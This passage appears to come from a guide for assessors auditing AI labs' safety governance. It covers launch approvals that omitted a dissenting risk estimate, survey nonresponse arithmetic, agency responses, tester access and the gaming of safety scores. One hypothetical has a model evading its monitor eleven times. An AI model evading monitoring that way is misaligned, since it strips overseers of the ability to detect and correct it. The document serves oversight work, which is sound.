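The assessor should interview these people separately and ask what they remember before showing them the documents. Most will sincerely misremember how worried they were, because they now know how the launch went. Records from the time are more reliable, though they leave out informal conversations.

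In this case, the green box appeared a day before anyone had estimated the risk. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a template in which every box starts out green, but then a green box gives the signatories no information. The minutes mention "some concern about monitoring" but omit the 10 per cent figure. The chief executive says she never saw that figure, and the approval form contains only the analysts' estimate.

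The right choice depended on a risk estimate that one of the two people who signed had never seen. Suppose the second monitor would have removed the danger, and serious harm would be as bad as 50 weeks of delay. At a 1 per cent risk, the expected harm equals half a week of delay, which is less than the one-week wait for the monitor, so launching on time was right. At 10 per cent it equals five weeks, so the lab should have waited. Even an executive who gave the two estimates equal weight would have waited, because 5.5 per cent of 50 weeks is nearly three weeks.

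The assessor can reach that conclusion without knowing what the model did after its launch. The objection did lead the lab to arrange faster alerts, and the head of safety had argued for a better option before agreeing to a worse one. The assessor could usefully recommend that the lab attach any dissenting estimate to the approval form in its author's own words, then check on the next visit whether it has.

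The assessor should pick several launches at random, including some that went well and some that the lab delayed. A single launch could be unusual, and a lab that chooses which one to show will choose a good one. If important objections go missing in 30 per cent of decisions, reviewing one randomly chosen decision has a 30 per cent chance of revealing the problem, and reviewing five has an 83 per cent chance.

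### What a survey with 40 replies proves

The lab also shows the assessor a staff survey. It went to 100 people, 40 replied, and 36 of those said they were comfortable raising concerns. The lab correctly reports that 90 per cent of respondents are comfortable, but nobody knows what the other 60 people think. The share among all 100 could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of those 60 are comfortable, to 96 per cent, if all of them are.

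In general, if a share *r* of the staff reply and a share *p* of those say yes, the true figure lies between

*pr* and *pr* + (1 − *r*).

The width of this range is 1 − *r*, the share of people who didn't reply. Here it is 60 points, no matter how the 40 people answered. To narrow it to 10 points, the lab would need replies from 90 people.

A consultant might instead report 90 per cent with a margin of error of about 9 points. That margin covers only chance variation in a random sample, but these 40 people chose to reply. Frightened people are less likely to reply, so the missing answers are probably less favourable than the ones the lab has. They could also be more favourable, if most staff were content but too busy to reply and people with complaints made time.

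The assessor can narrow the range without reaching everyone. If an outside interviewer picks 20 of the 60 at random, persuades all of them to talk in confidence, and finds that 8 are comfortable, that suggests about 24 of the 60 are, which makes 60 of the 100 altogether. This 60 per cent is a much better estimate than 90, though 20 interviews still leave considerable uncertainty.

Even an accurate figure would measure only how people feel. The colleague who wrote "nearer 10" evidently felt comfortable enough to object, but the number still didn't appear on the approval form.

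### Doing the same for an agency

Suppose the lab later told a government agency that its model had evaded the monitor eleven times. The report arrived in a shared inbox on a Friday evening, and an analyst read it the following Tuesday. A week later the agency asked for transcripts. In the fifth week an official advised the minister that no action was needed.

When an organisation does nothing about a problem, there is no signed decision to examine, so the assessor has to work out who could have acted and when each of them learned of it. Public bodies leave more evidence of this than companies do, because other public bodies check them.

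National auditors can examine whether an agency had the staff and systems it needed, but their remit may be narrow. Britain's National Audit Office, for example, can't by law question the merits of a policy's objectives. It could report that an agency had nobody able to read the transcripts, but not that the minister should have given AI a higher priority.

In the United States, inspectors general work inside agencies but also report to Congress. They can read internal emails, and some can examine classified work. The NSA's inspector general could in principle check how the agency reviews unreleased AI models. But inspectors general are vulnerable to dismissal, and in January 2025 President Trump removed about 17 of them at once.

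Public inquiries can compel ministers to give evidence, as the UK Covid-19 Inquiry did. They usually begin only after something has gone badly wrong, so they rarely examine decisions that were just as poor but turned out well by luck.

Records of exercises avoid the problem of hindsight because officials write them before the real event. Suppose an agency rehearsed an AI incident and discovered that nobody read the shared inbox at weekends. If it lost a weekend for the same reason in a real incident 18 months later, it couldn't attribute the delay to bad luck. If the agency has since marked the recommendation to fix the problem as complete, the assessor can check by sending a test message on a Friday evening and seeing when someone answers.

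The assessor should still be fair about the final advice. If the transcripts showed that the evasions were trivial, taking no action was reasonable, but the agency took too long to decide. If nobody at the agency could understand the transcripts, the advice was a guess, even if nothing went wrong afterwards.

### Who can see what

| Assessor | Can usually see | Usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Published frameworks, test summaries, lawsuits and resignations | Objections that stayed inside the organisation |
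| Regulator | Unredacted reports, documents it requests and, in the EU, the model itself | Conversations nobody wrote down, and documents it doesn't know to ask for |
| Embedded reviewer | Drafts, meetings and daily work | What colleagues say once the reviewer has left the room |

Outside testers see more of a model than the public does, but the companies control much of what testers can publish. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that testers need its approval to publish results from pre-release testing, and that it has the final say over what appears in its own reports. Google DeepMind also has the final say over its reports. It pays its testers, and says the payments never depend on their conclusions.

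Access is also of little use if testers don't have time to use it. OpenAI gave METR early access to its GPT-5.5 model, but METR chose not to evaluate it directly, partly because it lacked the capacity and partly because it was already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment. Testers who do examine a model still learn little about who objected to its release.

A reviewer who works inside a lab for months could watch the green box appear, but would find it hard to stay independent of people they work with every day. For this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long the inspectors it stations at nuclear power plants can stay at one site. An AI lab's reviewers would also need an employer other than the lab, and a right to publish that doesn't depend on the lab's goodwill.

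Regular scoring gives every organisation a reason to work on its score. If SaferAI's 65 criteria all counted equally, a company that wrote one good paragraph and rose from 0 to 75 per cent on a single criterion would add about 1.2 points to its total. That would be enough to put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic without anyone changing how they work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that companies outside the leading five had the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria, and suggests that companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises when they are under less pressure to carry them out.

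California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, so the company's lawyers have a reason to prefer "may" to "will". SaferAI marks frameworks down for that wording. A company could avoid both the fine and the lower rating by making detailed promises about things that are easy to do, such as holding a meeting or sending a reminder.

Random checks of real decisions are harder to prepare for, because a lab can clean up one launch record but not all of them. Staff might still learn to keep their doubts out of writing, so an assessor who finds five launches in a row without a single written objection should probably investigate further.
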